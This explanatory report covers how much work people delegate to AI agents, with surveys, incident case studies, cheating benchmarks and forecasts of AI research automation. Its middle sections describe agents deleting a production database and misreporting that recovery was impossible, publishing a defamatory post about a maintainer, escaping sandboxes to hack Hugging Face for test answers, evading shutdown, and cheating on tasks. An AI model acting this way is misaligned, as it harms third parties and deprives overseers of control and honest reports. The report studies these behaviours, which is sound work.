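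When Anthropic asked users what they hoped for in ten years, over half wanted to work with AI on things that felt meaningful, and just over half wanted it to take over the tedious parts of their jobs. People who want both will readily hand over some tasks and resist giving up others. More experienced workers thought AI could do less of their work, and they were especially likely to say it could not replace building trust and managing people. If users get what they hope for, delegation could grow quickly in routine work without spreading to whole jobs.

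### Ten steps before a person steps in

Businesses supervise their deployed agents more closely than those expectations might suggest. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams for *Measuring Agents in Production*. Their main results cover only the 86 survey responses about systems in use or in a pilot. Of the 60 builders who answered a question about how many steps their agent took before a person intervened, 68% said at most ten and 47% said fewer than five.

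In 16 of the 20 interview cases, developers laid out the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent, which prepares insurance approval requests for clinicians, always checks the patient's coverage, then whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then the risks. It works through each task on its own but cannot change the order or the goal. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it restricted the agent to a sealed test environment.

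The teams kept their agents simple mainly to make them reliable. Errors became more common as tasks grew more complex, and most teams had no quick way to catch them. A coding agent can run tests, but the insurance agent's developers may learn of a mistake only when a patient's approval is delayed or someone loses money. So 74% of the builders who answered a question about evaluation relied on people to check results.

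Cost and speed mattered less. Teams said running an agent cost very little compared with paying an expert, so cheaper models alone would give them little reason to let agents run longer. Two-thirds of the systems could take minutes or longer to respond, and some interviewed teams ran theirs in hourly or overnight batches. The argument that people will be replaced because they are too slow is therefore weak for such work.

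Security and compliance also limited what the agents could do. Of the deployed systems, 69% retrieved confidential data. Some teams gave agents read-only access or the same permissions as the employee using them, and others put strict checks between agents and live systems. When asked about their top challenge, 38% of builders named core technical performance, 17% compliance and only 3% governance. These answers may understate the effect of rules, because a team that builds a read-only agent to satisfy its security department may no longer see governance as a problem.

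The study is independent of any single AI company, though Google and Amazon were among its funders. Its respondents came largely from the researchers' professional networks and from events linked to the University of California, Berkeley, and it omits failed projects. Its data date from April to November 2025, when the leading models were much weaker. Pan and colleagues think human involvement may last as a deliberate design choice. Repeating the survey could test this. Most agents should now take far more than ten steps if weak models caused the short runs, whereas runs should have lengthened mainly in coding if the cause was the difficulty of checking results.

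Surveys by companies that sell agents give a different impression. Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* found that 86% of organizations deploy coding agents for production code and that more than half use agents for multi-step work. Both figures are consistent with the ten-step result, because an agent that takes four steps and then waits for approval is doing multi-step work, and a company can count as using coding agents while its programmers review every change.

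### Costs that begin once the agent works

Some of the work of checking AI output falls on people who never chose to use an agent. Interviewees described what Huxiu translates as "Claude grenades", such as seven pages of AI-written instructions that one employee sent to the IT team. The sender saves time, but her colleagues have to work out what she wants. At another company, the chief investment officer found that AI-generated financial forecasts were based on outdated assumptions. An employer that counts only the sender's saved time will overestimate the value of delegation.

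Customers can also hold a company responsible for what its AI does. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot misinformed him about a discounted fare. The chatbot had only given advice, whereas an agent that could issue tickets or refunds could cause larger losses before anyone noticed. Pan and colleagues found that companies often start with agents for their own staff, where mistakes do less harm, and require approval at critical steps when agents deal with outsiders. City AM's *Anthropic: AI hasn’t caused job losses yet, but hiring is slowing* reports that Anthropic's researchers expect legal limits, technical integration and the need for oversight to hold back deployment, perhaps for years.

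Even a working system may not be worth keeping. Huxiu describes a large law firm whose operations director planned to build a recruitment dashboard with AI. He dropped the idea because ready-made software cost $30 to $100 a month and the firm would have had to maintain its own version. An equipment manufacturer found that AI could easily translate its product's interface into ten languages, but abandoned the feature because it had no staff to support customers in those languages. In both cases AI reduced the work of building a first version, but not the years of upkeep or customer service that would follow. Neither these examples nor studies of successful deployments can show how often companies cancel agent projects.

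The work of maintaining agents can also delay the effect of better models. Developers tailor an agent's instructions and tests to one model's behaviour, and a newer model may break them. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed therefore kept old models running alongside new ones. A business with a reliable ten-step agent may leave it unchanged long after a model that could handle a hundred steps becomes available.

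## Case reports of agents acting beyond their instructions

Businesses can choose how much autonomy to give an agent, for example by making it stop every ten steps, but some agents have acted with more autonomy than anyone chose to give them. If the models themselves are the main cause of this, autonomous behaviour could spread even while companies keep their settings cautious. If the main cause is that people leave agents with more access than they need, people can prevent much of it without waiting for better models. The best-documented cases from 2025 and 2026 involve both causes, in very different proportions.

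### A database deleted during a freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was testing a coding agent from Replit that could also change a live database. He directed the work himself and had told the agent not to change any code without his permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). The project was also under a "code and action freeze", which should have kept live systems unchanged. The agent deleted the database anyway, including records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported.

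Lemkin made the loss public himself. When he questioned the agent, it replied that it had run commands without authorization and that a rollback was impossible. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Replit's documentation describes a rollback that also reverses database changes. According to the software writer Vanlightly, Lemkin eventually tried the rollback despite the agent's claim and got his data back, which kept his lasting loss small.

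The model disobeyed a plain instruction, but the freeze evidently didn't block anything, since the agent was still connected to the live database. If it had been able to reach only a test copy, the same mistake would have done no harm. Lemkin contributed by letting an experimental tool work on live data, though Replit designed the product and had more control over that connection than he did. The permissions therefore seem mostly to blame. In general, according to Stein, the model determines how prone an agent is to misbehave, while its tools determine whether the misbehaviour does harm.

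### An attack on a software maintainer

In early 2026, an anonymous person set up an agent called MJ Rathbun to find and fix bugs in scientific software. It ran on OpenClaw, a program that people install on their own computers to keep an agent working. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* quotes the operator's later description of the setup. The agent had its own GitHub account and its own website, where it could publish without approval. The operator told it to blog often and to set its own timers for almost everything, including checking for replies.

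An AI agent proposed a minor speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, closed the proposal. Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, describes how the agent responded with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused Shambaugh of prejudice. Shambaugh found obvious factual errors in the agent's writing.

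Shambaugh noticed the attack because he was its target. When the agent told its operator about the bad reaction, the operator answered "you should act more professional" and kept it running for six days after the post appeared. Shambaugh had to defend his reputation, and the damage spread when an Ars Technica reporter covered the case using AI-fabricated quotes, as The Shamblog recounts.

It is uncertain whether the agent acted alone. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that it wrote and published the post without the operator's instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while posing as an agent. The code proposal, the attack and a later apology all fell within 59 hours of continuous activity, and the long posts followed one another faster than a person could have researched and written them. This is strong evidence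 against a human author but much weaker evidence that the agent acted without instruction, because the public record would look the same if the operator had sent a one-line instruction.

OpenClaw stores an agent's personality in a text file, SOUL.md, which the agent can edit. Rathbun's file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down". The operator didn't know when that instruction had appeared, so the agent may have added it. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". Under Feng and colleagues' levels, the operator declined to act as an approver and became an observer.

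Even if the agent wrote the post unprompted, the user contributed most to the harm by letting it publish without review. The model still played a part, because the agent publicly attacked a named person, which goes beyond the instruction in its file to hold its ground.

### Who was posting on Moltbook

MJ Rathbun had spent time early on at Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents only that opened in late January 2026. Owners registered their OpenClaw agents, which could then post, comment and vote. A "heartbeat" timer woke each agent, typically every four hours or more, to read the site and decide whether to write anything. Within days the site was full of claims of machine consciousness and manifestos against humanity, and it had a religion based on crustaceans.

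Journalists around the world noticed the posts, while security researchers found an ordinary flaw in the site. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security company Wiz, reports that anyone could read and change the site's database. It also reports that only 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, and that people could post as if they were agents. According to Fortune (2026), the open database exposed the agents' access keys, more than 35,000 email addresses and thousands of private messages. This serious breach came from how people had built the site, not from what the agents wrote.

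In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the agents' heartbeat timer to estimate how much of the activity people had prompted. An agent that posts only when the timer wakes it should leave fairly even gaps between posts, so Li divided the standard deviation of each agent's gaps by their average. Gaps that average four hours with a standard deviation of one hour give a score of 0.25, while gaps of ten minutes, ten minutes and twelve hours give a score above 1. Li classed agents scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and those scoring above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and the rest were unclear. Li also traced six viral episodes, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

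Moltbook's security problems made it possible to check this method. The site went offline for 44 hours, and owners then had to log their agents back in by hand. Agents with irregular timing made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours afterwards, far above their share of all agents. So irregular agents tended to have attentive owners. But an attentive owner doesn't necessarily dictate the posts, and regular timing doesn't show that the ideas came from the model. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that owners write files that set an agent's beliefs, topics and posting rules. If an owner used such a file to make an agent discuss consciousness every four hours, Li's method would class the agent as autonomous.

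Most of the apparent initiative on Moltbook therefore came from users, and the site's weak controls let people pass as agents. The models wrote the text, but the records can't show how much of it they would have written without such files.

The site's later history also counts against a lasting shift. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, found that about 185,000 agents had posted or commented by October, roughly 12% of those registered. The number active each week peaked near 124,000 around the launch and then fell by more than 90%. Li found that three-quarters of the agents that had looked autonomous later disappeared. Even an always-on agent needs someone to keep it running, and most of these owners seem to have lost interest.

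### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in computer systems. OpenAI (2026) says it had made the models less likely to refuse such work and had left out the filters that block it in public products. The models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger internal prototype, ran in a closed environment whose only outside link was a program for installing software packages.

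The models found an unknown flaw in that program and used it to reach the internet. They then inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to get them. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that thousands of agents got out of the test environment and hundreds joined the attack.

OpenAI's security team discovered the unusual activity. Hugging Face's staff, helped by their own AI agents, had separately detected and stopped the intrusion. The models had taken test answers from the company's database and used other people's accounts on four outside services. OpenAI paused training for two weeks. It later acknowledged dozens more incidents, including attacks that affected government websites in the United States and Australia and leaks of ChatGPT users' private images.

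OpenAI had asked the models to hack and had lowered their resistance to it, which explains why they attacked something but not why they attacked Hugging Face. Nobody had named Hugging Face as a target, and the models' permissions didn't allow the attack, but they found a flaw that let them go beyond those permissions. The models therefore contributed more to the outcome than the agent in the Replit case did, since that agent used access it already had.

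A smaller incident shows the model's own contribution more clearly. OpenAI told a model to post the results of a research task only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The instructions for the project it was working on, NanoGPT, said to submit results on GitHub. The model followed the project's instructions, spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access and posted the results publicly. Earlier models hadn't found a way through and had given up on that part of the task. The conflicting instructions led the model to try, and it succeeded because it was more skilled and persistent than earlier models. Restrictions that stop one model may therefore not stop its successor, even if nobody changes them.

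Such incidents can happen without an escape. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models also gained unauthorized access during testing, but that the company had accidentally given them internet access.

### Fifteen minutes to notice, hours to stop

OpenAI announced tighter controls in August, but on 20 September another of its models reached the internet. The company had started a training run in which an agent practised searching for information in a stored copy of the web instead of the live one. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the agent found a gap in the filtering of web address lookups and used it to send queries to a public chatbot.

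OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model kept running for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). The clearest loss was OpenAI's time. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the company stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and resumed training 11 days later, on 1 October. There may have been other harm, since Kahn notes that the research firm Transluce found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September.

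Permissions explain more of this incident than of the July one. The agent used a connection that OpenAI had left open, though it still had to find it, and asking a chatbot questions is an ordinary way to look for information. OpenAI had argued that the run was safe because the model couldn't reach the live internet and because monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Monitoring did detect this one, but detection doesn't reduce an agent's autonomy unless it leads to the run being stopped.

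Hidden human steering is a much less likely explanation for the two OpenAI incidents than for Moltbook. OpenAI ran the agents involved, investigated its own systems and had good reason to mention a human culprit if it found one.

### Attackers who hand over the work

Criminals and spies, like other users, can have AI assist their work or act as an agent. Earlier threat reports described AI as an amplifier that helped existing attackers. In November 2025, Anthropic described an espionage campaign in which people still chose the targets but AI carried out most of the operational steps.

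Stein attributes cyber espionage in 2025 to the misuse of general-purpose tools for running code, which ordinary programmers also give their agents, so the change didn't depend on specialised tools. The attackers were the main cause, since they wanted the harm and delegated the work to the model. The model contributed by being able to do the work and failing to refuse it. Tighter permissions help less here than they did for Lemkin, because the attacker sets them.

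Attackers also have fewer reasons than businesses to keep people involved. They don't answer to customers or pay for damage to the systems they break into. When they decide whether a person should approve an agent's actions, the main loss they consider from an error is the risk of being exposed. Cyberattacks may therefore shift to autonomous agents sooner than legitimate office work does.

The before-and-after comparison is weak evidence of a trend. AI companies choose which of the misuse they detect to report, and they are more likely to report a new kind of attack than another fraudulent email. In one campaign, attackers delegated most of the operation to AI, but attackers in many other campaigns may still use it only to write messages and fix code. The break-in at Hugging Face went further in one respect, because no person had chosen the target.

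### How often agents cheat

One good case report is enough to prove that a behavior is possible, but case reports can't show how common it is, because nobody counts the runs in which nothing went wrong. The number of known cases also depends on how hard people look. OpenAI found dozens more past incidents after it began reviewing its records.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases that combine overreach with deception, and five in which the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. Eighteen of the incidents came from METR's own capability tests, and METR left out some of the cheating it found there. No agent in these cases effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. That conclusion may not hold for incidents outside the collection, because an agent that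 did erase the evidence would be less likely to appear in it.

To estimate a rate, researchers must give many agents the same tasks and count every run. The AI safety company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, does this for 20 models. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the scenarios covered 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times.

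Cheating included tampering with the program that scored the work, reaching a goal in a way that undermined it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. As in the Replit case, the agent had the access it needed to cause the damage.

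Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. The models faced the same scenarios, so most of the spread probably comes from differences between the models, including how their developers trained them. Astra had the lowest rate and is one of the most capable models available, which suggests that more capable models don't necessarily cheat more.

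Small differences between the lowest rates mean little. If each scenario had a single variant, a model would have 125 runs, but 62.8% of 125 isn't a whole number, so there were probably more. Even with 250 runs, a rate of 0.8%, the best score, would mean the model cheated twice, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Chance can't explain the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%.

*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, all five models cheated on some cybersecurity tasks and most wouldn't admit it when asked. These results don't necessarily contradict the low scores, because a model counts as having cheated if it does so even once, and a model with a rate of 0.8% would very likely do so after enough runs. The two sets of results also came from different tasks. The institute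 didn't prompt any model to cheat, and it counted an agent as cheating when the agent went outside the scope of the task or broke an explicit rule. It used another AI to review each run and treats its results as lower bounds because the reviewer may have missed some cases.

Neither set of tests measures how often agents overstep in everyday use. A scenario can reveal cheating only if it contains a shortcut or a boundary to cross, and many real jobs contain neither. Real jobs can also involve much higher stakes. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, relays the argument that cheating on minor tasks is a warning about serious ones. That is plausible if the same trained habit causes both, but a model might be more careful when the possible damage is obvious. Gray Swan could test this by running the same scenario twice, once with a worthless file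 and once with another team's only copy of its work.

An agent that cheats less often can still cause more incidents if people trust it with more tasks. Suppose a company gives 1,000 tasks a month to an agent that cheats in 8% of them, which results in 80 incidents. It then switches to an agent that cheats in 0.8% of tasks, comes to trust it, and gives it 20,000 tasks a month. The company now has 160 incidents a month, and it probably checks a smaller share of the work.

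## Scenarios and forecasts for more autonomous use

How often agents overstep in the coming years will depend heavily on how much work people give them and what triggers that work. Autonomous use could grow in at least five ways. Some require better models, and others only require people to use existing models differently. But human attention, the law or developers' choices could keep AI mainly amplifying people.

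### Longer tasks that a person starts

On the best-documented route to more autonomous use, a person still starts each job, but the jobs get longer. One reason is the handovers between person and AI. Demirer and colleagues (2026), cited by Johnston and colleagues, found that AI raises productivity most when it can carry out several steps in a row. If an agent can do every step of a ten-step job except the fifth, someone has to take over, do that step and hand the job back, so they can't spend the day on something else. If the next model can do the fifth step too, both handovers disappear. A small gain in capability can therefore greatly increase how long people leave an agent alone.

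Codex users already request larger jobs than they did in late 2025, but people still give most of the direction. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that in a typical Claude Code session, the person makes most decisions about what to do and Claude makes most decisions about how to do it. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that people at the company intervened at least once in over half of the successful research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

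The first sign of acceleration would be that people intervene less often on long tasks with no drop in success. Longer running times alone wouldn't show this, because an agent can run for hours while someone corrects it every ten minutes. The most likely obstacle is the work that remains after the agent's task is done. In a second paper, Demirer and colleagues show that large gains on single tasks only partly carry over to finished output, because the people who handle later steps remain a bottleneck, as Amdahl's law would suggest.

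### Agents that start work themselves

People who have to request each job can delegate only what they remember to ask for. Always-on agents remove that limit by checking for work themselves, and falling prices make it cheap for them to do so all day. Existing agents mostly monitor or prepare things, as OpenAI's Pulse does overnight and the invoice agent does when it reads the accounts each morning.

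False alarms may limit the use of always-on agents more than price does. Suppose an agent checks for work 144 times a day and there is almost never anything to do. If it wrongly acts on one check in a hundred, it will do something unwanted about ten times a week. An agent that waits for requests avoids most of these decisions. Always-on agents therefore need to be very good at recognizing when not to act, a skill that tests of task completion hardly measure.

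The first sign of acceleration would be users letting these agents send messages and buy things, and leaving those permissions on after the first few weeks. A jump in sign-ups would be much weaker evidence, because most owners on Moltbook quickly lost interest.

### Agents dealing with other agents

Once one side of a transaction uses agents, the other side has a reason to use them too. A supplier that receives 500 automated requests for a quote can't have a salesperson answer each one. Growth in deals between agents could look sudden. If firms meet at random, both sides will have an agent in only 1% of deals when a tenth of firms use agents, but in 25% when half do. Because a fivefold rise in adoption produces a 25-fold rise in these deals, a long period with few of them would be weak evidence about later growth.

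Agents already work with other agents inside firms, where they start subagents and check one another's work. This is fairly easy to arrange because one owner sets all the permissions and bears all the losses. Between firms, most of the evidence comes from experiments such as Anthropic's trading markets. Real companies would need to know whether an agent's promise binds them, who pays when it misreads an offer, and whether the other side has planted instructions in its messages. A first sign that firms were letting agents make deals with each other would be standard contracts that settle these questions, since firms would have little reason to pay lawyers to write them if a person were still reading each deal.

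### Agents that no company supervises

People run agents on their own machines for privacy, to avoid usage charges, or to get around a provider's restrictions. OpenClaw, the program behind MJ Rathbun, shows that this takes little skill. But an agent on a private computer may still send each request to a company's model, and the company can then refuse the request or close the account. To avoid the provider's control completely, a person has to download a model's weights and run the model herself.

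Models with downloadable weights trail the best closed ones, so this route will probably lag behind the others. A self-hosted model may later handle the autonomy a closed model can handle today, but without the provider's monitoring. Agents that run on downloaded models and stay active for months would be a sign of this shift, though hardware costs and waning interest will keep many from lasting that long. Email providers, banks and code-hosting sites can also block agents that rely on their services, even when no AI company can.

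### AI research inside laboratories

AI companies have an unusual reason to automate their own research, because a better research agent can help build its successor. Competition adds to the pressure to automate. The three leading laboratories have published figures on their progress.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* uses ratings from the company's own models to estimate that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, so Campbell (2026) sensibly puts "leads" in quotation marks in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. OpenAI reported in September that it had built an "automated research intern" and aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but Google DeepMind reported in October that it had found no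 significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

| Laboratory | What AI did | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Led 26% of research and development work | Supervised it |
| OpenAI, mid-August 2026 | Worked 3.1 agent-days for each human workday in research | Set priorities, judged results, decided what to scale or release |
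| Google DeepMind, October 2026 | Wrote most production code | Steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes |

These figures can't be used to rank the laboratories because each measures something different. An agent can lead work that a person also contributes to, so the same laboratory could report both Anthropic's 26% and Google DeepMind's 88%. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, 3.1 agent-days measures how much work OpenAI hands over and doesn't mean that agents could replace three researchers. Anthropic counted 19 agent hours per employee hour in its research organization in the same month, but different ways of counting probably explain much of the gap between its figure and OpenAI's.

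Google DeepMind's position then seemed to change. In an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The October report had attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organizational investment. Things may have changed in the weeks between, or Kavukcuoglu may have used a looser standard in conversation. Both statements could also be true. If new ideas are getting harder to find, progress would slow without AI's help, so a steady trend could hide how much AI contributes. The measured index deserves more weight than the interview, but it can't rule out a large contribution from AI.

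### How much faster Anthropic's research has become

The only detailed outside check is METR's review of Anthropic, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR placed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff in the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens.

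METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 19 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

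Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. One possible reason is that the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's later progress look faster than it was. Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The doubling is a serious estimate by people who saw more evidence than they could publish, so readers have to take part of it on trust.

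Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much faster methods would have to improve for AI capabilities to progress twice as fast. Capabilities improve through larger training runs and better methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to supply all of the acceleration. If methods used to contribute *a* to the rate of progress and computing power *c*, methods must now contribute 2(*a* + *c*) − *c*, or 2*a* + *c*. Methods must therefore improve three times as fast as before if the two contributions used to be equal, or 2.5 times as fast if computing power contributed half as much as methods.

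Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so progress in methods grows with the square root of each. If experiments stay the same, tripling progress takes nine times as much research labour. Allowing for uncertainty, she gets a range of four to nine times, then raises her estimate to roughly ten because the easy discoveries are made first.

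The result is very sensitive to the choice of a doubling as the overall speed-up. If methods and computing power contribute equally, an overall speed-up of *r* requires (2*r* − 1)<sup>2</sup> times the labour, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find.

| Overall speed-up | Research labour needed |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.4 times |
| 1.4 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 times | 9 times |

Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, close to her estimate. These reports are weak evidence for that estimate. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey on model use provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample, its framing, and the difficulty of answering such questions accurately.

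Even a tenfold speed-up needn't mean autonomy. Cotra compares it to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside, which would make AI a very powerful amplifier of their work. Autonomy depends on who chooses the research. OpenAI sorted its agents' output tokens by phase of research and found that every category grew between January and August, while high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the total. Token counts understate planning, though, because deciding on an experiment may take a few words and running it may take thousands of lines of code. If agents began choosing which projects to continue and researchers rarely overruled them, that would be the first sign that autonomy was increasing along this route as well as speed.

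Forecasts of when that might happen rest on little data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's figures and projected that Claude would lead internal research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. The dates depend heavily on the choice of curve. A straight line from 1% in February to 26% in August reaches 50% around February 2027 and 100% a year later. An S-shaped (logistic) curve through the same two points reaches 50% in October 2026 and 90% by about February 2027.

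METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The most plausible one is still a shortage of computing power for experiments. Laboratory work is another bottleneck for research outside computing. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that scientists use AI heavily but that it helps less with laboratory work. Fast automation of AI research would therefore not carry over directly to biology or chemistry.

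### Two ways AI could remain an amplifier

Human attention could limit autonomy even if models keep improving. Suppose a researcher works eight hours a day and needs two hours to direct and check each day of agent work. She can oversee at most four agent-days per day. At OpenAI's August figure of 3.1 agent-days, she would spend more than six hours directing and checking. To oversee more than four, she would have to check less or have something else do the checking.

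The law can keep such a cap in place. Mitchell and colleagues note that the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including the ability to intervene and to override or disregard the system's output. They object that such rules barely address whether a person can realistically do this for each decision. A company could then comply by paying someone to approve every decision without reviewing it. Liability is harder to avoid this way, because a company that has to pay for its agent's mistakes loses money whether or not somebody approved them.

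Some hiring data fit this path. Johnston and colleagues cite a study of job postings by Chen and colleagues (2026), which found that demand and skill requirements fell in jobs prone to automation but rose in jobs where people work with AI. If attention and liability are the real limits, the ratio of agent hours to human hours should level off even as models continue to improve. Cheap, trustworthy automatic checking would remove much of the limit, as would courts accepting a nominal approval as adequate care.

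On the other path, developers choose designs that don't act. Some may do so for safety, as with Bengio's Scientist AI, and some buyers may prefer a system that gives a well-calibrated probability to one that does the job. Such designs exist mostly as research, though people already pay for ordinary chatbots, which leave the acting to them. Developers who chose this path would have to compete with companies that sell agents, and outsiders could still build an agent around a predictor. A leading laboratory selling its best model only without tools would be strong evidence for this path. Laboratories now compete on how long their agents can work, so the cap on attention looks much more likely than restraint in design to keep people involved.

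### What published scenarios assume about delegation

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, describes a fictional AI company that uses agents first to write code and then to do research. Its staff become managers of AI teams, and by the summer of 2027 most of them can't usefully contribute. The scenario then splits into two endings, depending on whether the company decides to keep relying on a system that the staff have reason to distrust.

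The AI Futures Project published a revised model in December 2025 that put the full automation of coding several years later than its AI 2027 scenario had. Events since then suggest faster progress. Mowshowitz puts the acceleration at Anthropic several months ahead of the original scenario, and Cotra argues that simple extrapolation from METR's result gives much shorter timelines than the AI 2027 team has projected. Faster progress at one laboratory on well-specified tasks doesn't confirm the rest of the scenario, in which people also stop checking the AI's work.

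Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject that part in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish inventing AI methods from making useful products, and both from the slower process of changing how organizations work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and production lines around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of specifying tasks for AI and controlling it. They think companies will want that control because unreliable systems lose them money and customers.

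The two accounts disagree less about what models will be able to do than about whether caution will slow their use. In *AI 2027*, a race leaves no time for caution. Narayanan and Kapoor expect thousands of companies to be cautious, each needing to be satisfied before it hands over important work. Both could be right for a while, with AI companies automating quickly and hospitals slowly. The accounts conflict sharply only if AI research speeds up so much that its products overcome the obstacles to automation elsewhere.

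Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* treats how much work AI does by itself as a separate variable in its model, alongside what AI can do, how much people use it, how much more productive it makes them, and how long displaced workers take to find a new job. In the modest scenario, AI has about the same effect as the internet did, and US output in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI. In the substantial scenario, output is 8.3% higher and AI can do half of all knowledge work, most of that autonomously, but people still do most knowledge tasks without it.

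As a made-up example, suppose people use AI for 40% of the work it can do, and AI does 60% of that work alone. AI would then do 12% of all knowledge work autonomously (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6, where 0.5 is the share of knowledge work AI can do). People would still do or direct the other 88%, even in a scenario that Anthropic calls a revolution in knowledge work.

In the extreme scenario, AI does nearly all knowledge tasks autonomously and creates essentially no new ones for people. Output in 2030 is 32.4% higher, and workers' share of income falls from about 60% to 45.2%. Anthropic thinks this would probably require both recursive self-improvement and fast adoption. It doesn't assign probabilities to the scenarios. Some of the economists who reviewed a draft thought the extreme scenario was closer to a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show.

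Fortune (2026) reports that the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas dismiss forecasts of double-digit growth within a decade. Moll lists five conditions that would all have to be met, including automation spreading far faster than it has before. If each had an independent 70% chance, the chance of all five would be only 17%. They probably aren't independent, since very capable AI could help with several at once. Anton Korinek, who leads economic modelling at Anthropic, agrees that adoption is important. He told NPR's *A new Anthropic model* (2026) that even amazing AI has no economic impact if nobody uses it. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that Anthropic's economists think the next year or two could reveal which path is under way.

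Anthropic put its model's questions to 10,980 American adults. The typical answers implied something close to the substantial scenario, and about a tenth of respondents held views consistent with the extreme one. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists about a much more demanding milestone, when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens this century. The median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) 2047.

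Those medians largely conflict with *AI 2027*. Part of the difference comes from the word "every" in the milestone, which makes the date depend on the last occupation AI masters. AI could do most office work alone by 2035 and still miss the milestone because it couldn't match the best trial lawyers. The panel also answered in April and May, before METR's assessment of Anthropic. The milestone is about capability, so it doesn't predict when people will hand the work over, which could happen years earlier in software and years later in law.

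### Proposals to slow the frontier

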